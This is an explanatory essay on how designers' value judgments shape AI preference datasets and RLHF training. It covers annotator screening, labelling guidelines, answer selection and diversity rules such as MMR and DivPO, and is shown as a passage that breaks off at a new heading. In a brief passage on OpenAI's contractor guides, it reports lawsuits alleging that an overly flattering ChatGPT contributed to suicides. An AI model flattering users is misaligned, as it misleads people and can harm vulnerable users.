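# Designers' value judgments in AI training data labelled as user preference

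## What a preference label is and how a value judgment enters it

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a label that marks one answer as better. Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude on such datasets. Recommender systems, which pick the videos, posts or products a person sees, learn in a similar way from records of what people clicked or watched. Both kinds of data only partly reflect what users, or people in general, prefer, although developers usually describe them that way. The people who build a dataset also decide which prompts to include, which answers to compare, what to look for in them and which labels to correct afterwards. Some of those decisions express the builders' own views about good answers, such as that they should vary, avoid repetition or refuse a dangerous request.

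A designer is anyone who decides how to collect, filter, correct or describe the data. An annotator is someone the designers pay or invite to compare answers, and who may never use the finished system. A user is someone who uses that system for their own purposes.

Assistants need this kind of training because a language model first learns only to predict the next word in a large amount of text, so it tends to reproduce whatever the text contains, including abuse and errors. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, annotators rank answers. Developers then combine the rankings where several annotators have judged the same answers. Next, they use the results to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, they use its scores to adjust the assistant.

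### The record and its three sources

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write a single record as four items: a prompt p, an answer A, an answer B, and a label y for the better of the two. They break the probability of getting any particular record into three factors:

Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | A, B, p)

The first factor is the distribution of prompts, or which questions appear and how often. Annotators write many of the prompts, and the designers' requests affect what they write. For example, the collectors of PRISM, one of the datasets in the study, encouraged annotators to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The second factor is the distribution of answers to a given prompt, which mostly depends on which language models the designers run and how they run them. The third factor, the distribution of labels, is the only one that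 the word "preference" describes, and it depends on the other two. If both answers to every question about abortion are equally cautious, the labels can't show whether anyone would have preferred a bolder one.

Preference labels come from several kinds of interface. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, shows three examples. Paid labelers compare answers on a purpose-built screen, ChatGPT offers a user two answers side by side, and visitors to Arena, a public website, put a question to two models and vote for one or call a tie. Anthropic's early interface had eight grades of preference and no midpoint, so a labeler who saw no difference still had to favor one answer. Before training, the developers reduced the eight grades to "better" or "worse".

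The answer marked as better is called "chosen" and the other "rejected", regardless of who or what marked them. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, and that the chosen one need only be clearer, safer or less wrong than the other.

### How labels become behaviour

To train on pairs like these, developers need to connect a label, which is all or nothing, with a score that a program can nudge up or down. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose each answer has a hidden score r. Then the probability that a judge marks A as better than B is

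P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give A an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result. Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, treats the formula as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stayed in use.

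A reward model is usually a language model with an added part that outputs one number for each answer. During training, it incurs a penalty on every pair of answers, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded label. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below. Training reduces the total penalty across all pairs. The developers then have the assistant write new answers, score them with the reward model, and make high-scoring answers more likely, while keeping the assistant fairly close to the version they started from. The single score has to reflect many things, which Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface.

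*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), introduced a way to train an assistant without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by dividing its probability under the current assistant by its probability under the starting version, taking the logarithm, and multiplying by a constant. With these scores in the Bradley-Terry formula, each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The adjustment is strongest for pairs in which the rejected answer currently scores higher.

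In either method, the label determines which answer goes in the "chosen" place, and swapping the two answers makes training push the other way. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with an artificial rule, reflecting no person's preference, that an answer with more bold section headings was better. They applied DPO to a small Llama model that wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. After training on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two, the model wrote 81.1, far more than any answer in its training data, and turned nearly every word into a heading. With the same pairs reversed, it wrote 1.1, and with three headings on both sides, it wrote 6.1. Ordinary training should not be expected to overshoot this far, because real labels are never as consistent as this rule.

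### Four ways to become the chosen answer

In an invented example, a traveller asks what to take to sleep on an overnight flight. Answer A names a prescription sedative and a dose. Answer B suggests earplugs and an eye mask, and advises asking a pharmacist before taking any drug. The dataset lists B as the chosen answer. How did B get that label?

The traveller may have picked the answer on Arena or in a side-by-side test. The label then records the choice of someone who had a use for the answer. Economists call a preference inferred from a choice a revealed preference, and it may not match what the person wants.

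A paid annotator may instead have marked B as better because the guidelines favoured answers without drug doses, though the same annotator might have wanted A on the same flight. OpenAI's researchers were unusually frank about the role of guidelines in their work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Coyne quotes them as writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they go on to explain that they wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases with the annotators in a shared chat room.

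B may also be labelled the preferred answer because a larger model wrote it, without any comparison of the two answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs in which the chosen answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. Geng and colleagues had proposed this kind of rule as a cheap substitute for a judge.

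A designer can also reverse a user's vote. Movva and colleagues found that voters in Arena data tended to favour answers that complied with harmful requests over refusals, and they swapped the chosen and rejected labels in up to 1,000 such pairs. Other teams revise labels on a far larger scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and had people and language models re-judge part of the pool. In the stage that involved people, a language model drafted a separate guideline for each pair, and annotators corrected the drafts for the pairs they checked by hand.

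All four histories produce the same record, which contains the prompt, B under "chosen" and A under "rejected". Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to a popular training library, prescribes those columns for both reward models and DPO, with no column for who or what made the label. PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, the guide to another library, defines the chosen column as the response the human annotator preferred, judged by "some pre-set criterion". It does not specify whose criterion, and pairs made by a size rule would fit the same format.

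Part of the history sometimes survives outside those columns. Liu and colleagues could still separate the pairs that people had originally labelled from the rest of their pool. Community Alignment, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, keeps annotator identifiers and some written explanations. Outsiders can seldom learn much more. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

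### Normative priors

When the traveller picks B, designers have chosen which two answers to show but have not had to judge which is better. The guideline against doses and the reversed vote both depend on such a judgment. Each involves a normative prior, which is a designer's judgment of what answers ought to be like that is made independently of users' choices and changes the labels. Deleting a pair also changes the labels, because it removes that pair's label.

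The size rule, which labels the bigger model's answer as better, is a borderline case. It is mostly a guess about quality, and anyone can check the guess where a question has a correct answer. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports such a check. The size-based label agreed with the known correct answer about 66% of the time on reasoning problems and 85% to 89% of the time on search tasks. Those figures cover only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right, roughly a fifth of the total; in most of the others, both answers were wrong. A rule like this can therefore mislabel a pair by its own standard, whereas a normative prior supplies at least part of the standard.

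Human annotators also make errors, or at least score inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where one annotator had scored answers to two similar prompts. The typical PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of these cases. Clearer questions and repeated measurement might reduce this noise, but they would not remove a normative prior. An annotator who more carefully follows the guideline against doses will rank B first more consistently.

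Annotators can disagree for reasons other than error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research that traces disagreement to ambiguous wording, differing interpretations and differing values. A designer who settles a disagreement by majority vote, and treats the minority as noise, is choosing whose reading the model will learn from.

The word "prior" comes from statistics, where it means almost the opposite, a starting estimate that counts for less as data come in. Movva and colleagues use one to predict individual taste. They estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, though most preferred lists. For each annotator, they began with the average taste, assumed a bell-shaped spread of individual tastes around it, and revised the estimate using up to 16 of that person's own conversations. If someone kept picking paragraphs, the estimate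 would move towards paragraphs. The same paper treats the Arena votes differently. Repeated choices of harmful answers did not change the view that refusing was better, and were instead the reason for reversing the labels.

### What a designer's rule may rest on

A designer who puts such a rule into the data can defend it with one of three claims, each open to a different kind of objection.

One defence of a designer's rule for preference data is that it predicts what users want. The Olmo 3 team noticed that chosen answers were much longer than rejected ones, and that models trained on them became wordy. They filtered their chat data so that the two lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), because too much verbosity "can be undesirable for common real-use settings". That is a claim about users, which evidence from users could disprove. But the team chose its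 final settings by informal "vibe tests" and by weighing benchmark performance against length, neither of which measures what users choose. The rule is close to a statistical prior if the designer would drop it on learning that users like long answers. If nobody checks, or the result would make no difference, it works as a normative prior, even though it is defended as a prediction.

Another claim is that the rule serves users' own good, even against their choice. Movva and colleagues reason this way when they recommend adapting a model to a person's taste in formatting but not in politics, because they fear this could funnel people into echo chambers. Their restriction limits what a model may learn about an individual and does not change the labels, but the same reasoning could justify changing them. Evidence that people choose political answers they agree with would not count against this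 reasoning, since the concern is based on their doing so. The designer must explain what is good for the user and also why the designer is entitled to act on it, and critics who call the rule paternalistic would dispute that entitlement.

The remaining claim is that the rule protects other people or the company. A helpful answer may perfectly serve someone who wants help with a crime while harming the victim. The company's interest can enter the label just as directly. Coyne gives "Which best fits company policy?" as an example of a question for annotators whose job is to apply the designers' views. The user's preference doesn't rebut the claim of protection, because that claim isn't about the user. The claim does require evidence of the harm and some reason to think that changing the label prevents it.

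A single rule can draw on all three. The guideline against drug doses might reflect a belief that most travellers would prefer the earplugs, a worry about mixing sedatives with in-flight wine, or a lawyer's advice, and the label would be the same in each case. Later sections test three kinds of rule against these claims: those that favour diverse answers, those that penalise redundancy, and those that put safety first.

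## Choosing the annotators, their instructions and the answers they compare

Before annotators compare any answers, designers choose the annotators, decide what to tell them and select the answers to show them. Each of these decisions can change the labels, even if no one alters the annotators' choices.

### Hiring people who agree

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe four screening tests. Candidates labelled text as sensitive or not, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. Both tests measured how often a candidate agreed with the researchers' own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the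 topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used their judgment to make the final selection, with "soft cutoffs" at 75% agreement and a writing score of 6.

Testing whether candidates agree with the researchers makes sense when the questions have a right answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project that trained Scale's workers with about 100 comparisons labelled by the researchers. The paper acknowledges that its questions had no unambiguous right answer, especially when two outputs were similar. On such questions, a candidate who agrees with the researchers may just share their taste.

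An invented example shows how the cutoff on an entrance test can reverse the majority view among annotators. Suppose 100 people apply. On contested items, 60 of them favour answer A, while the other 40 and the designers favour answer B. On everything else, all the applicants agree with the designers. The test has 40 items, and candidates must match the designers on at least 30 to pass. A-supporters miss every contested item, so they all fail if the test has more than 10. The 40 B-supporters who remain then label every contested pair for B, although most applicants favoured A. If the test has 10 or fewer contested items, everyone passes and the pool keeps its majority for A.

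Removing these applicants would also look like a gain in quality, because agreement on contested items would rise from 52% between two applicants picked at random (0.6² + 0.4²) to 100% between any two who remained.

Real candidates don't always answer consistently, so the milder test is more harmful than it seems. Suppose each person gives their usual answer only 90% of the time. With 8 contested items, nearly all the B-supporters still pass, but only about 54% of the A-supporters do. That leaves roughly 32 A-supporters and 40 B-supporters, so B now has the majority.

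OpenAI selected its annotators less mechanically than this. The screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened group did. This is some evidence that the screening had little effect on the overall result. It is weaker evidence about contested items, because InstructGPT followed instructions so much better than GPT-3 that people with quite different values could all prefer it.

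The choice of judges matters more where people disagree. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and score the answers. They then simulated small panels that each picked a favourite model for everyone else. For the US population as a whole, panels of 100 men made worse choices than panels of 100 people drawn from the full sample. Panels of 100 white participants did slightly better than mixed panels for the average person, but worse for people who were not white. Even the most popular model in the US was the top choice in only 45% of the opening rounds where it appeared, so whichever model a panel picked, many people would have preferred another.

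Anthropic's researchers selected annotators without an agreement test (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. When they later compared labels, researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. This method leaves more room for annotators to differ from the designers, although choosing good writers still reflects the designers' view of whose judgment counts.

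### Telling annotators what to look for

Changing the instructions can reverse a label even when the annotator and the answers stay the same. OpenAI's researchers told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. An annotator who followed both sets of instructions could mark a helpful but risky answer as better in the training data and worse in the evaluations. The evaluation guidelines also counted rambling and repeating information from the question as faults.

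Some instructions probably affected the finished model's behavior. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to reward epistemic humility, a willingness to admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspected that the instruction was partly responsible for such hedging, but they did not test this by training a model without it.

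OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they listed other influences, including the annotators and the customers who supplied most of the prompts. Many of those customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased it towards the company's own networks. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

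More recent guides for ChatGPT leaked in September 2026. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations. The contractors read the prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several answers. According to one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Internal documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop describing itself in human terms.

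Users write the prompts in this process, but they don't rate the answers. When writing the summary, the contractor at least tries to work out what the user wanted, sometimes with the help of notes on that person's earlier chats. The rule against flattery, however, is based on a claim about what is good for users, so evidence that they enjoy flattery would not count against it. OpenAI has reason to worry about flattery, because several lawsuits allege that an overly flattering model contributed to suicides.

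Anthropic's 2022 instructions gave annotators much more freedom. The researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", but on honesty told them that "lying isn't helpful". Even so, annotators often preferred answers with web links that did not work, though they could have checked the links by clicking.

### How much detail it takes to pass on a view

A brief instruction like that one may change little. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested this on hate speech in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had everyone judge the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows how often annotators in each group agreed, along with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 0 for chance and 1 for complete agreement.

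| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about what they personally felt | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition seem to have relied on their own views, and it took a detailed manual to get them to apply someone else's. The experiment was small and covered a single task, so the figures may not apply to comparisons of chatbot answers. But it gives a reason to doubt that a phrase such as "appropriately warm" is enough to produce uniform labels. OpenAI's contractors also had other guides and Slack channels, which could have filled in the details.

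Röttger and colleagues call annotation descriptive when it invites annotators to apply their own beliefs, and prescriptive when it asks them to apply one belief that the guidelines set out. A researcher studying how people perceive hate speech needs descriptive data, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive data. When annotators disagree under prescriptive annotation, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were unclear, and the designers should fix the problem. Under descriptive annotation, the disagreement may be what the designers wanted to measure, though they then struggle to tell a sincere minority view from a careless mistake.

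Neither approach is better in general. Descriptive data can represent a population only if enough of its members judge each item, which may take dozens or hundreds of people. Prescriptive guidelines never cover every case, and writing them means choosing one belief over others. But if the designers publish the guidelines, outsiders can read that belief and object to it. Röttger and colleagues warn against choosing neither approach, because the resulting labels neither record a range of views nor apply a single one consistently.

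In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) applied this distinction to data for training assistants and added another. Designers may ask a broad question, such as which answer is better, or name specific qualities, such as honesty. A broad question can still come with strict rules. OpenAI asked annotators which summary was best, and its guidelines for summarising books even recommended the present tense. Anthropic named the qualities but left their meaning open. Someone who saw only the question on the annotator's screen could therefore misjudge how much freedom the annotator had.

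### Why an annotator's judgment should count

How much freedom annotators should have depends on their role, and Coyne distinguishes three possible roles. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, so the designers can overrule any judgment they think is wrong. Under the evidence model, annotators know something the designers do not, about the facts or about what a community thinks, so it would be irrational for the designers to ignore them. Under the authority model, annotators represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature, so their decisions bind the designers even where there is no correct answer.

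Each role requires a different way of collecting data. The table summarises Coyne's recommendations and splits the evidence model in two, because knowledge of facts and knowledge of public opinion need different methods.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with each other | Usually one verdict, with disagreement treated as noise |
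| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Look for agreement among annotators | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not require agreement with designers or with each other | Keep the percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to produce this? | Do not require agreement with designers or with each other | A question of fairness, with majority rule as one starting point |

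Problems arise when designers combine methods that suit different roles. A cutoff for agreement with the designers suits the extension model, but it would defeat a project meant to discover community standards, because it removes people who disagree with the designers. In the invented example with 100 applicants, the test with 20 contested items works perfectly if the aim is to copy the designers. As a survey of opinion, it turns a 60% majority for A into unanimous support for B. Presenting those labels as the public's would be misattribution, which a later section discusses.

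Coyne classes InstructGPT as mainly extension and Anthropic's 2022 project as mainly evidence. Anthropic's researchers hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd", but only 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons, with one annotator per prompt, according to a later count in the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset. Errors can still average out across many similar prompts, but there was no second annotator to correct a mistake on any particular prompt.

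Coyne also argues that Anthropic diluted its workers' independent judgment by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. This criticism may be too harsh, since Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and hear about problems. The chat room where OpenAI's researchers settled edge cases is a clearer example of researchers influencing workers' judgment.

One objection to the authority model is that annotators work for the company and so can hardly have authority over it. Coyne replies that a company could do what governments do when they set up independent agencies and accept their decisions. Even with randomly selected annotators, this would work only if the company left them alone once they had started and accepted results it disliked.

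The three roles can also divide up the work on a single answer. In the traveller's choice between the sedative and the earplugs, whether the dose is correct is a factual matter, so pharmacists could supply evidence. How warmly the assistant phrases its advice is a matter of style, and Coyne thinks companies may largely decide that for themselves because the product is theirs. Whether an assistant should give out doses at all is harder to place, because it depends partly on facts about harm and partly on how much risk adults should be free to take. Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for each quality, which would at least spare annotators from answering all of these questions with one click. Someone would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final score.

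### Choosing the answers

Labels can reveal annotators' preferences only about features on which the compared answers differ, however carefully designers choose the annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer on offer is secular, religious users' votes can't show that they wanted a reply that draws on their faith.

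Kirk and colleagues used 21 models to get a variety of answers for the PRISM dataset. Each conversation opened with up to four answers, each from a different model. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the system recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation. After that, the participant chose between two answers from that same model, which were more alike than the opening answers and received closer scores. The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, an approach called descriptive annotation.

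PRISM instructed all the models to use no more than 50 words, partly to spare participants and partly to keep length from distorting the scores. As a result, it cannot show whether anyone would have preferred a 300-word explanation. Even with the limit, answers with more characters tended to score higher.

Answers from 21 leading models expressed a narrower range of values than people preferred in a survey by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday prompts, having selected the answers to express different values. Some answers were more traditional and others more secular. Some emphasised self-expression, and others economic and physical security, which the researchers call survival values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When the models answered the same prompts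 in English, all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, and their scores matched only 41% of the human ones.

Drawing several answers from the same model did little to diversify the values they expressed. On average, a set of four included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write all four answers together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", those figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither kind of value.

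They also tested the effect on training. They kept PRISM's prompts and used a language model as the judge, which always marked the answer closer to a chosen value, such as tradition, as better. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers barely moved the assistants towards that value, and their success rate against the untrained versions stayed close to chance. With answers from the diverse-values instruction, it rose to between 70% and 90%. The same judge made the labels and graded the results, so the results depend on how that model rates closeness to each value. The test still isolates the effect of the answers, because the judge and the prompts stayed the same.

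The Community Alignment dataset, which came out of this work, uses that method. In the first round of each conversation, annotators saw three answers written as a set to differ in values, plus an ordinary answer from a Llama model. The dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, about two-thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

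The diverse-values instruction reflects the designers' judgment that disagreements about values are worth measuring. Unlike a rule that marks the more varied answer as better, it lets annotators choose either answer. An annotator who likes the ordinary answer can pick it every time, and a dataset full of such choices would count as evidence against variety. However, answers written to contrast in their values may differ less in other ways that matter to users, such as how practical they are.

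Earlier labels can also limit which answers later annotators see. For part of its data, Anthropic had a model write several answers, usually 16, and showed annotators the ones that a reward model trained on previous comparisons scored highest. This improved the quality of the options. But if the first annotators disliked blunt answers, the reward model would screen out many blunt answers, and later annotators who liked bluntness would have few chances to choose one.

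### What a forced choice leaves out

The last decision before annotators compare answers is which judgments they can record. Most preference datasets keep only a winner and a loser, and other information can be lost in several ways. OpenAI's interface for InstructGPT encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the ties when they trained the reward model. Anthropic's researchers, whose interface had no midpoint, left out comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference. In both cases, the resulting data did not distinguish strong preferences from mild ones and excluded comparisons where people saw little or no difference.

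This makes it hard to tell why people are split. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 50 choose each one. They might all have picked at random because none of them cares, half might strongly want A and the other half B, or every one of them might see serious reasons on both sides. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the two answers equal scores in all three cases. But if nobody cares, either answer will do, while if two groups strongly disagree, that is a reason to offer them different answers. If everyone is torn, it might be best for the assistant to ask a question before answering.

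When only one annotator judges each pair, the data doesn't show how people's preferences are split. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, give the example of a question about the best season of the year, with "Fall" and "Summer" as the answers. If the annotator picks fall, summer is recorded as simply worse. The researchers suspected that reward models would do badly on questions with several good answers, and on pairs that say the same thing in different words, such as "Fall" and "Autumn". They asked three people to estimate how many out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. The correlation between a reward model's predictions and these estimates was 0.80 when a question had one correct answer and 0.57 when it had several. For reworded pairs, the correlation was about the same as for other pairs (0.63 against 0.64), which did not support the second suspicion.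 The test was small and relied on guesses about other people's tastes, but it supports the worry about questions with more than one good answer.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models disagreement within a person, whose several priorities may conflict. Someone may be unable to give an answer they would stand by when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers, and may not care whether it spares an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they have to choose, both cases produce an ordinary label. An annotator comparing the sedative with the earplugs could be torn, as in the first case, between respecting the traveller's right to decide and worrying about what they might drink on the plane.

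Some priorities concern a system's behaviour as a whole, and no single comparison can express them. Suppose an annotator wants an assistant to treat politicians of all parties alike. This annotator would accept a joke about one politician if the assistant would joke about the others too, but sees only one joke and one refusal. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases cannot reveal the most strongly interdependent priorities at all, even when the designers know that people might hold them. More annotators or more careful ones would not solve this, so designers would have to ask about the priority directly.

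A simpler remedy for indifference and inner conflict is to let people say that they can't decide. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences, because an undecided response shows that the options are closely balanced. But the simulated people reported their indecision reliably, and real annotators might use the option to avoid hard work. Another method is PRISM's slider, which records the strength of a preference and produces scores that designers can later convert into winners and losers. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider demands more thought and adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

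## Diversity rules that decide which answer or list counts as better

The designers of the Community Alignment dataset showed annotators varied answers but let them pick whichever they liked. Other designers replace the annotator's choice with a rule that marks the more varied list or the rarer answer as better. Some of them use such a rule to predict what users want, while others treat diversity as a goal in itself.

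### Penalising similarity within a list

A search engine that ranks pages only by relevance may fill its first results with near copies of one page. To prevent this, Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed building the list one item at a time. Each step adds the item that scores highest on a formula they called maximal marginal relevance (MMR):

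λ × relevance to the query − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already on the list

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 only relevance counts, and at 0 only difference from the items already picked.

Suppose the traveller from the earlier example searches for advice on sleeping on planes, and the results have room for two of three pages. Page A, a guide to earplugs, has a relevance of 0.90. Page B, almost the same guide on another site, has a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Page C, about choosing a seat, has a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity to A of 0.20. A goes first. With λ at 0.7, B then scores 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.31 and C scores 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.36, so C takes second place. With λ at 0.9, B takes second place, with 0.67 to C's 0.52. B and C tie when λ is 0.75.

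If a developer turned these lists into a preference pair, the list with C would be the chosen one at a weight of 0.7 and the rejected one at 0.9, even though the pages and the traveller were the same. The weight also affects later data, because users can't click on B if C has replaced it.

Carbonell and Goldstein did not think one value of λ would suit everyone and wanted users to set it. They suggested starting at about 0.3 to look around a subject, then moving to about 0.7 to focus on part of it. In their pilot study, five undergraduates tried MMR and ordinary ranking without being told how either worked, and four of them chose MMR for a final search. The students liked MMR for finding their way around and ordinary ranking for looking at related documents in a narrower area. Five people are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that the right amount of variety depends on the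 task.

The argument for removing repetition is stronger for summaries, because repetition defeats the purpose of a summary. Someone who asks for a summary has more or less asked for the repetition to be removed. A designer who fixes λ for every search is not acting on any such request.

### Marking a rare answer as chosen

An assistant asked for a story several times may also repeat much the same characters and events. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, trace part of this to the mathematics of training. If training only maximises the reward model's score, always giving one top-scoring answer is optimal, even if others tie with it.

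Developers soften this by keeping the assistant close to its starting version. If training works perfectly, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β controls how closely the assistant must stay to that version. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.90 and 0.88, the higher-scoring one becomes 1.2 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.01.

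Annotators also contribute to models giving similar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that annotators tend to favour answers a base model already finds likely, even among answers matched for correctness. Collecting more votes would not remove this tendency. A rule that favours rare answers therefore works against annotators' choices. But a choice between two single answers can't show whether people want ten answers to differ, so the rule doesn't necessarily override a wish for sameness.

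The scale of the problem is in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but 36 other images appeared, some of them in answers that offered several metaphors. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so people who want variety may be able to get it without any change to the training data.

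Lanchantin and colleagues changed the data. Their method, DivPO, makes each preference pair in four steps:

1. Sample a number of answers to one prompt from the assistant.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Put the answers near the top score in a high group and those near the bottom score in a low group. A setting called ρ fixes how near, as a share of the distance between the top and bottom scores.
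4. Mark the rarest answer in the high group as chosen and the commonest answer in the low group as rejected.

Suppose four answers score 0.90, 0.88, 0.30 and 0.25, and ρ is 10%. The scores span 0.65, so each group covers 0.065. The high group holds the answers at 0.90 and 0.88, and the low group holds those at 0.30 and 0.25. If the answer at 0.88 is rarer than the one at 0.90, and the answer at 0.30 is more common than the one at 0.25, the dataset will record that the answer at 0.88 beat the one at 0.30. This pair leaves out the answer with the highest reward-model score, which ordinary DPO would have paired with the answer at 0.25.

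As long as ρ is below 50%, the chosen answer always has the higher score, so every label would match the reward model's ranking. The designers' view is visible only in which pairs they made, so an auditor who checked the labels one at a time would find nothing odd.

"Rare" here means rare among the assistant's own answers. Lanchantin and colleagues measured rarity by the probability the model gives to an answer, by how often the answer's words appear in the other answers, or by using another language model to judge it. Llama 3.1, the model they trained, named more than 10% of its invented people Astrid, so the name was common by these measures even though few real people have it.

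That example comes from a task in which the model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. Answers in the right format earned a reward of 1, and all others earned 0. All the valid answers tied, and the researchers used them as both the high and the low group. They labelled the rarest valid answer "chosen" and the most common "rejected", so these pairs record only rarity. To keep the model following the format, they added other pairs in which a valid answer was preferred to an invalid one.

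The rule increased diversity, as intended. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 descriptions of people with each trained model and counted the different names, cities and occupations as a share of the valid answers. When they rebuilt the pairs from the model's latest answers throughout training, the average was 54.1% after DivPO and 8.5% after ordinary DPO, compared with 24.1% for the starting model. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between the DivPO and DPO scores in percentage points.

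Their other headline figure, a 74.6% gain in story diversity, is again relative to DPO and was measured on lists of five keywords for a story. Quality fell by 6.4%. When a model expanded the keywords into one-paragraph stories, distinct words increased by about 15% at the same setting, and quality fell by about 2%.

A reward model supplied those quality scores, so they don't show whether readers wanted the variety. Human evaluations can miss this too. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) asked people which of two sets of answers was more diverse, which a person can judge without wanting diversity.

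### Later training methods

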